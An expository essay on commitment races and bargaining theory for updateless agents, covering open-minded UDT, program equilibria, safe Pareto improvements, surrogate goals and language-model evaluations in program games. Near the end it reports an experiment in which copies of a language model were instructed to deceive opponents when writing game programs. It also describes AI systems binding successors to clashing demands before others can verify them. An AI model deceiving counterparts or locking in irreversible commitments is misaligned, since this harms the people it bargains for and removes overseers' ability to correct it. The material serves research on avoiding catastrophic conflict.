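| When the predictor dares, Alice | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Average if *p* = 5% | Average if *p* = 50% |
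|---|---|---|---|---|
| dares | 0 | −10 | −0.5 | −5 |
| swerves | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Suppose Alice starts with no idea that crazy predictors exist. She plans to dare, expecting the predictor to swerve, but then sees it dare. If she is closed-minded, she dares anyway and crashes. If she is open-minded and decides she should have set *p* at 50%, she swerves.

A normal predictor can exploit this by daring, because it foresees that daring will make Alice think of crazy predictors and then swerve. Alice gets −1, although the predictor would have swerved if she had been closed-minded.

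Macé and colleagues therefore define two versions of open-minded updatelessness. The *ex ante optimal* version always follows the policy that looks best from the revised prior. The *unexploitable* version does the same unless the revision would let an opponent exploit it, in which case it keeps to a policy that was acceptable before its awareness grew. In this game, an Alice who follows the unexploitable version dares and crashes into any crazy predictor she meets.

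No agent can satisfy both standards in every case. When *p* is above 1/10, swerving is the better policy by Alice's revised prior, but a normal predictor can exploit it. Daring prevents the exploitation but loses 10*p* points in expectation, more than the 1 point she would lose by swerving. The paper favors the ex ante optimal version because the other puts too much weight on avoiding exploitation. If Alice endorses her revised prior, she has to accept that some opponents will exploit her.

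The conflict between the standards is narrower if Alice can randomize. Macé and colleagues have her either dare or swerve in each situation, but she could borrow from the fair policy and swerve with a probability just under 90% when the predictor dares. If a normal predictor can foresee these odds but not the outcome, it expects slightly less than −1 from daring, so it swerves for −1. Alice then gets 0 against a normal predictor and about −1.9 against a crazy one, for an average of about −1.9*p*. This beats always swerving if *p* is below about 53%. Above that, she does best to always swerve and accept being exploited.

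### Racing to shape each other's awareness

Kokotajlo objected that open-minded agents could still end up in a commitment race. If acting crazy leads others to revise their priors, agents will commit to crazy strategies so that others become aware of those strategies and give way. He allowed that a prior may be harder to influence than ordinary beliefs, because an agent doesn't revise its prior when it sees behavior it had already thought possible. But he expected this to solve only part of the problem.

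The reply was that Alice is no worse off than if she had known about crazy predictors all along. She would have wanted to swerve then too, and normal predictors would have exploited that. Others can influence her prior only by making her aware of things she would have wanted to know about from the start. In return, she can keep thinking about the game without fearing that a new idea will leave her worse off by her own revised standards. Kokotajlo asked how this differed from ordinary exploitation, in which people threaten someone who is known to give in.

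The reply works well against opponents that only pretend to be crazy, since pretending doesn't change how many really are. It works less well against opponents that really bind themselves. As one commenter pointed out, an ordinary opponent that managed to commit first is equivalent to a crazy one. If many agents commit because they expect open-minded agents to give way, the probability of meeting a committed agent will be high under an accurate prior, and Alice's best policy may then be to give way.

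Kokotajlo suggested earlier that an agent put off thinking about hostile agents until it has found a good way to bargain. This doesn't fully protect Alice, because even if she controls which possibilities her own reasoning turns up, the predictor can make her aware of the crazy type by daring.

Alice might also prefer to become closed-minded. Macé and colleagues list three possible reasons: open-mindedness may take more computation, it may lead her to beliefs or preferences she doesn't currently endorse, or others may treat her differently because of it. For example, a closed-minded policy may be easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. The third reason could restart the race, because agents would gain by closing their minds before they met.

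Open-mindedness also corrects only oversights, not the deliberate ignorance of each other's demands that DiGiovanni described in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. The two drivers who started from 0.96 each already knew that the other might dare, so revising their priors would not have helped unless it also gave them better odds. DiGiovanni adds that updating works well in most of life, so an agent might find it hard to switch to updateless decision-making for a critical negotiation, and others might not believe that it had switched.

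### Learning which prior to use

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) gives a different reason to revise priors: UDT may never learn what situation it is in. Demski imagines a counterfactual mugging in which Omega returns every week to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss. Had the coin landed the other way, Omega would have paid $10,000 for every week in which the agent would have given up its $100. Judged by the prior, paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 a week, so a UDT agent pays forever. Demski expects many people to feel foolish by the hundredth week, and more so if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin.

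Several readers felt no such unease, and Demski conceded that the example would persuade only people who already half agreed. A second example shows more clearly how a prior can go wrong. Suppose a UDT agent's prior assigns a 50% chance that it will be born in a world of lizards that reward anyone whose policy is to behave updatefully. If the reward is large enough, the agent refuses counterfactual muggings on Earth, even after seeing that it lives there. Agents need broad priors to learn about the world, but a broad prior contains many worlds as strange as the lizard world, and a UDT agent keeps taking them into account.

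A condition that Demski calls Eventual Learning would prevent this. Let *P*ₜ be what the agent would believe at time *t* if it updated on everything it had seen. The agent follows UDT but uses *P*₍f(t)₎ as its prior, where *f*(*t*) may lag far behind *t* but grows without limit. With a lag of half its lifetime, an agent in week 100 would choose policies using the beliefs from week 50. It would eventually stop paying Omega over the old coin toss but could still pay over a new one.

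In bargaining, the lag would limit how long an agent resists a demand. An agent that refuses because its old prior favored refusing will eventually treat the other side's commitment as a fact and respond to it, so a patient opponent could wait until then. Demski uses Eventual Learning mainly to show what UDT lacks and doesn't endorse it as a requirement of rationality.

The positive argument for revision is that an agent's designers may be unsure which prior to give it. Suppose they know exactly what humans value and how to build a UDT system, and they want it to use humanity's prior, but they have only narrowed that prior down to two candidates. If the system can find out which is right, they would want it to update on the answer rather than keep compromising between the two. Demski thinks people are in a similar position, because they are still working out which prior they endorse.

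One commenter objected that no agent can know in advance which updates are safe, since an opponent might punish it for updating on which beliefs it endorses. Demski was willing to assume this problem away in idealized results, and hoped that agents could keep some of the gains from updatelessness without sacrificing too much in any one possible world. Suppose Omega will come five times and the agent starts with $500. Demski looks for the number of payments that maximizes the product of the agent's final wealth in the two possible worlds. Paying twice leaves $300 in one world and $20,500 in the other, for a product of 6.15 million. Paying once gives 4.2 million, three times 6.1 million, and five times zero, so the agent should pay only twice.

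### Formal work since 2024

Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) turns this idea into a proposal. It divides the prior into hypotheses and treats them as parties to a negotiation. If they can't agree, the agent falls back on acting updatefully. Otherwise, it chooses the policy that maximizes the product of the hypotheses' gains over that fallback. This prevents a hypothesis about a strange world from determining what the agent does everywhere just because its stakes are large.

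The method has trouble with hypotheses whose utilities are exactly opposed. Any gain for one is a loss for the other, so the product can't rise above zero, even if a third hypothesis could gain at no cost to either. The agent is then indifferent between that improvement and the fallback. Demski thinks further work can probably improve on this. The bargaining also takes place inside a single agent, so two agents that used the method could still make incompatible demands of each other.

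Other researchers propose that agents stay updateless about the physical world but learn freely about logic. A reader of Soto's post favored this because it never discourages an agent from thinking clearly. Soto replied that other agents might still try to gain by ignoring what they could calculate, especially if they committed early. A commenter on Demski's essay connected this idea to infra-Bayesianism, in which an agent plans for the worst case over a set of probability distributions. The commenter expected it to imply something like Eventual Learning, though this had yet to be proved.

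*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) includes a test of such agents on Newcomb's problem. The agent can take an opaque box alone or together with a box that contains $1, and the opaque box contains $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take it alone. With these amounts, taking only the opaque box is better when the predictor's accuracy exceeds 55%. The agents consistently chose the best policy across different levels of accuracy. But the predictor had no payoff of its own, so the test didn't involve the conflict that produces commitment races.

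Another open question in 2024 was whether an updateless agent would want to remain one. A property "tiles" if an agent with that property will preserve it when the agent can modify itself or build a successor. Demski knew of no theorem showing that UDT tiles, but *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketched basic results for several versions of UDT. Demski had said in the comments on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that any such result would need assumptions, such as that an agent's environment responds only to its policy and not to the reasoning behind it. Bargaining can violate this assumption, because an opponent may treat an agent differently if the agent's reasoning is easier to simulate.

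## The case for commitments that depend on the other side's program

Two updateless agents may clash because neither lets its demand depend on the other's. Such clashes might be rarer or less harmful if the agents made conditional commitments, in which an agent resolves to act in a certain way only if the other side has made a suitable commitment. Game theorists study these commitments using games in which players submit computer programs that can read each other's code.

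### Programs that read each other

Suppose two players play a Prisoner's Dilemma once. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, so two ordinary players both defect.

Suppose each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before choosing. In 1984 the economist Preston McAfee described a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both get 3. If one player switches to a different program, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium, a concept that Moshe Tennenholtz set out in 2004. The players don't need an unusual decision theory for this. As *Responses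 to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out, an agent that weighs only what its actions cause can submit such a program, because the other program will read it and react.

McAfee's program is brittle, since one extra space in the other program's code makes it defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses proofs instead. A program called FairBot searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two FairBots cooperate rather than wait for each other forever, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. The theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", it can prove the statement itself. If the statement "both FairBots cooperate" is provable, each FairBot finds a proof and cooperates, which makes the statement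 true. The system can prove this conditional, so by the theorem it can prove that both cooperate, and they do. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

Caspar Oesterheld published a version based on simulation in 2019. With a small probability, say 5%, the program cooperates. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. When two of these programs play each other, each simulation contains another, but every level has a 5% chance of ending the chain, so it stops after about 20 levels on average. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters of each other's policies.

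### Why readable code doesn't settle the split

Suppose Alice and Bob have 10 points to divide and get nothing if they fail to agree. Alice submits a program that demands 7 if Bob has submitted one particular program, and demands everything otherwise. Bob submits that program, which demands 3 against Alice's program and everything against any other. Neither can gain by switching, so 7:3 is an equilibrium. The same construction works for 5:5, for 2:8, and for almost any other division that both prefer to conflict. This result is the folk theorem for program games, which is related to the one for repeated games.

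Even the Prisoner's Dilemma contains a dispute of this kind if the programs can toss a shared coin. Alice and Bob might both cooperate on heads, while on tails Alice defects and Bob cooperates. Alice then averages 4 and Bob averages 1.5, which is still more than the 1 he would get from mutual defection. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* therefore distinguishes collective action problems, in which the agents want the same outcome and need a way to reach it, from bargaining problems, in which they want different outcomes. Conditional programs solve collective action problems, but DiGiovanni sees no obvious guarantee that greater capability will resolve bargaining problems.

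Programs playing Chicken can fail to agree even when each can read the other perfectly. In an example from *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024), two AI assistants arrange a meeting for people who prefer different times. The person who gets their preferred time earns 3 and the other earns 1, but both earn nothing if the assistants don't agree. Each person expects the other to submit a program that requests its owner's preferred time but yields to a program that never yields. The best reply is a program that never yields, so both people submit one and they don't meet.

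### Leaving the demands alone

Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer tried to reduce the damage from such collisions without saying who should get what. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022), the parties send representatives to play a game for them and jointly change the representatives' instructions. They don't need to estimate how the representatives will play, because the change leaves no party worse off in any case.

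Suppose two countries are about to fight over territory worth 10 to each. Each has an even chance of winning, and the war would do 4 worth of damage to each, so fighting is worth 5 − 4 = 1 to each. If they instead draw lots with the same odds, each expects 5. They can make the same demands they would have made anyway and draw lots only where they would have fought. The plan requires both to accept the odds, and a country may suspect the other of bluffing about its strength.

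DiGiovanni and colleagues build SPIs out of what they call renegotiation programs. Suppose Alice and Bob each demand 6 of the 10 points, and conflict gives both 0. Suppose also that neither can end up with more than 6, so the efficient deals, those that waste nothing, run from 6:4 to 4:6. Each submits a program that works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program can renegotiate too. If not, it acts on its original strategy.
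2. It works out what would happen if both sides followed their original strategies.
3. If the result is wasteful, it compares the sets of outcomes that each side would accept instead.
4. If the sets overlap, it plays the best outcome they share, using a selection rule fixed beforehand. If they don't, the original result stands.

Alice accepts any improvement that gives Bob no more than 4, and Bob accepts any that gives Alice no more than 4. The best outcome that both accept is 4 for each. They waste 2 points, but each gets as much as it would have by giving in to the other's demand. Alice can safely offer this because Bob does no better by fighting and falling back on 4 than by accepting 4 in the first place. Because each proposes a whole set of acceptable improvements, they don't have to agree in advance on a single one, which could have become another bargaining problem.

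Commitments that depend on the other side's program appeal to updateless agents because neither agent's demand has to depend on the other's. The other side's program affects only what happens if the demands clash.

The general guarantee is the lowest payoff a player receives in any efficient outcome. If Alice could have taken all 10 points, for example, Bob would be guaranteed only 0, the same as he would get from conflict. The guarantee matters most when conflict is worse than complete surrender. If a war would leave both sides at −50 and surrender would leave the loser at 0, renegotiation guarantees each side at least 0.

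The result also assumes that the players know each other's payoffs, submit their programs independently, and can read those programs exactly. If two programs have the same expected payoff, the players are assumed to choose the one that is willing to renegotiate to more outcomes. The selection rule must not leave anyone worse off when the players add options that are better for everybody. The players must also be certain that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate, or for adding the fallback to the outcomes they accept.

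Under those assumptions, renegotiation doesn't guarantee anything more. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that the players can renegotiate for many rounds, gain in every round, and still finish barely above the minimum. Alice may expect Bob to concede almost everything in the last round, so she concedes as little as she can until then. If Bob expects the same of her, they start at 4 and finish just above it.

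The assumption about punishment is now in doubt. In the 2026 *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni credits Lukas Finnveden with noticing that the published program offers its fallback to any program that can renegotiate. Bob therefore has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. The likely fix is for Alice to offer the fallback only if Bob doesn't respond to it by bargaining harder, but as of April 2026 DiGiovanni had not formally confirmed that this works.

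### Why a party might refuse to take part

A fallback can encourage people to take risks. Suppose Bob can either settle for 4 or demand 6, and thinks Alice will settle for 4 with probability *q*. Without a fallback, demanding 6 is worth 6*q*, so it beats settling only if *q* is above 2/3. With a fallback of 4, demanding 6 is worth 6*q* + 4(1 − *q*) = 4 + 2*q*, which beats settling even if Alice is very unlikely to settle.

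This hurts Alice if she expected Bob to back down. If she was 90% sure he would, demanding 6 was worth 5.4 to her. Once they have a fallback, Bob demands 6 as well and she gets 4, so she would rather not have the fallback.

Yudkowsky's idea of conceding in steps, from *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, has the same problem. An agent lists outcomes that get worse for both sides, such as (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98), where the first number is its own payoff. The other agent makes a similar list from its own idea of a fair outcome, and they settle where the lists meet. In the four-round Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, one agent might think 12:12 is fair and the other 11:13. They could settle on 10:11, which beats the 8:8 of constant defection. The second agent gets 11 instead of the 12 it would get by accepting the first agent's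 view, so it has no reason to exaggerate what it thinks it deserves.

Stuart Armstrong suggested a simpler rule in the comments: each side gets what the other considers its fair share. If Alice and Bob each think they deserve 6 of the 10 points, each gets 4, just as with renegotiation. But Alice's own payoff doesn't depend on how much she allows Bob, so she could cut his share out of spite without losing any points herself. Yudkowsky's steps at least reduce the other side's payoff for every departure from what an agent thinks is fair.

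These procedures give good incentives to agents that have already agreed to use them. DiGiovanni objected in 2023 that some agents won't agree. Imagine an AI system called Friendly that shares human values, and another called Clippy that doesn't. Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down, and wouldn't mind conflict much anyway. If Clippy joins the procedure, Friendly will know that the worst conflict has been ruled out and may demand more, so Clippy stays out. DiGiovanni suspects that Clippy is too confident, but notes that showing this would take a separate argument.

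Friendly could promise not to demand more if Clippy joins. To trust the promise, Clippy has to verify what Friendly would have demanded in a situation that never arose, which is harder than checking what a program does. The 2026 agenda describes two versions of the promise:

- **Participation independence:** an agent demands what it would have demanded if the other side had not taken part in the SPI.
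- **Foreknowledge independence:** an agent demands what it would have demanded if it had known, before setting its demand, that the other side would not take part.

Suppose an AI system demands 60% of a resource whether or not its counterpart takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the counterpart would refuse. The system meets the first condition but fails the second. Bob also fails the second condition if he demands 6 only because he expects a fallback.

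Renegotiation programs automatically meet the first condition when both sides commit independently. Together with the assumptions about punishment, this is enough to make each side willing to take part. DiGiovanni leaves open whether agents also need the second condition. The practical case for it is that an AI system makes conflict more likely if it raises its demands because it expects an SPI and then meets a counterpart that doesn't use one.

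### Surrogate goals and promises that outsiders can check

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a blog post the next year. An agent gives itself or its successor a new goal that doesn't otherwise matter, such as keeping a worthless statue intact. It then responds to threats against the statue exactly as it would to threats against what it really values. If smashing the statue is slightly easier than doing real harm, an extortionist will threaten the statue instead. The agent gives in as often as before, but loses only the statue when it refuses.

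Surrogate goals might be easier to trust than renegotiation, because a counterpart could simply verify that the agent's goal has changed. But it may matter whether the agent adopts the surrogate goal before or after setting its demands. If it adopts the goal first, it still cares about the threats its demands will provoke. If it sets its demands first, it can be reckless, because it knows the threats will target something it doesn't yet value.

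In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) look for SPIs that don't require anyone to read the other side's code or mind. They use promises that an observer can check afterward and that courts or a concern for reputation could enforce. In their main example, two countries dispute part of a seaway, and each can send its navy or merely announce its claim. Before acting, each secretly writes down one of those choices in a "token game". The countries have already promised to turn each pair of choices into a particular lottery over real actions.

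| The countries' choices | Payoffs by default | Payoffs through the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| The first sends its navy, the second announces | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both send their navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

The lotteries can improve on the default because they use claims to the whole seaway, which neither country would risk making alone. For example, a lottery gives the first country 5 and the second 2 by letting the first take the whole seaway two times in three and the second take it otherwise. Every payoff in the last column is 0.6 times the default payoff plus 2. (The paper prints −5.5 for a naval clash, but this formula gives −4, which the countries could reach by tossing a coin between both announcing and both sending their navies.)

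Multiplying all of a player's payoffs by the same positive number and adding a constant doesn't change which gambles the player prefers. So a country that would have sent its navy by default has the same reason to write "navy" in the token game, and no new reason to be aggressive. This avoids the problem with Bob's safety net, but it works only if the parties can gain something even when one of them yields. In the dispute over 10 points, the 6:4 and 4:6 splits already use up all the points, so a token game would have to leave those payoffs unchanged. But a formula of this kind that leaves both 6 and 4 unchanged also leaves the 0 from conflict unchanged.

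Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider parties that can credibly reveal what they would have done by default. If all the parties can do this, and they jointly promise actions based on what they reveal, an SPI exists whenever sensible play could still lead to a wasteful outcome. This result applies to the dispute over 10 points, but each party must again convince the others that it has revealed its real default and not a more aggressive one. Deciding whether an SPI exists can also be hard. When the parties can only promise not to use certain actions, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

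### Commitments that come too early

An SPI can't help an agent that has already ruled it out. The 2026 agenda warns that two AI systems may bind their successors to clashing demands before either can verify what the other has done. Each system could have promised to withdraw its demand if the demands clashed, but may have feared that the other would exploit the promise.

One proposal is to delay when commitments become binding. Agents would register commitments on a shared system, such as a blockchain, and could cancel them during a fixed period. Only the agent that registered later could make its final decision depend on the other's. Suppose Alice commits to daring in Chicken, and a second later Bob does the same without having seen her commitment. When he finds out, he can decide to withdraw his commitment unless she withdraws hers. Since Alice's commitment will become final first, she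 has little reason to back down, and Bob swerves. This prevents the crash but still rewards whoever commits first. It also works only if agents can't easily make binding commitments somewhere else.

DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use SPIs by default, but worries that early systems or the people directing them could rule SPIs out by mistake. For example, developers might, as a precaution, forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve the change, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't reach any humans.

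The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models endorse commitments that rule out SPIs, fail to suggest SPIs where they would clearly help, or misunderstand them. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes a workflow for these tests. The agenda reports only informally that models were "mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs" even with plenty of context. It adds that the range of conceptual tasks they can help with might grow quickly, so a judgment from April 2026 may soon be out of date.

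### Language models in program games

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can predict a strategy's behavior from its code. They gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88% accuracy when the researchers hid the strategies' names and 84.2% when they replaced nearly every meaningful name in the code with a random string.

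The researchers then had copies of Kimi K2, an open-weight model, write programs to play against each other. They told some copies to maximize their payoffs, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped. Each pairing played a series of ten matches, repeated ten times. Before each new match, a model could read its opponent's previous program and rewrite its own. The deceptive copies did not do much better than their opponents. In a simulation where successful types became more common, both the cooperative and the deceptive types could persist in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a second game, where players collected coins on a grid, the plain payoff maximizers took over.

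The programs read their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they also became simpler, and many ended up as variants of tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Much of the cooperation therefore seems to have come from repeated play, which doesn't require readable code. The models could also revise their programs after every match, whereas agents in a commitment race can't take back their commitments. In both games the players did well if they all cooperated, so the experiment provides little evidence about what models would do if each insisted on a different split.
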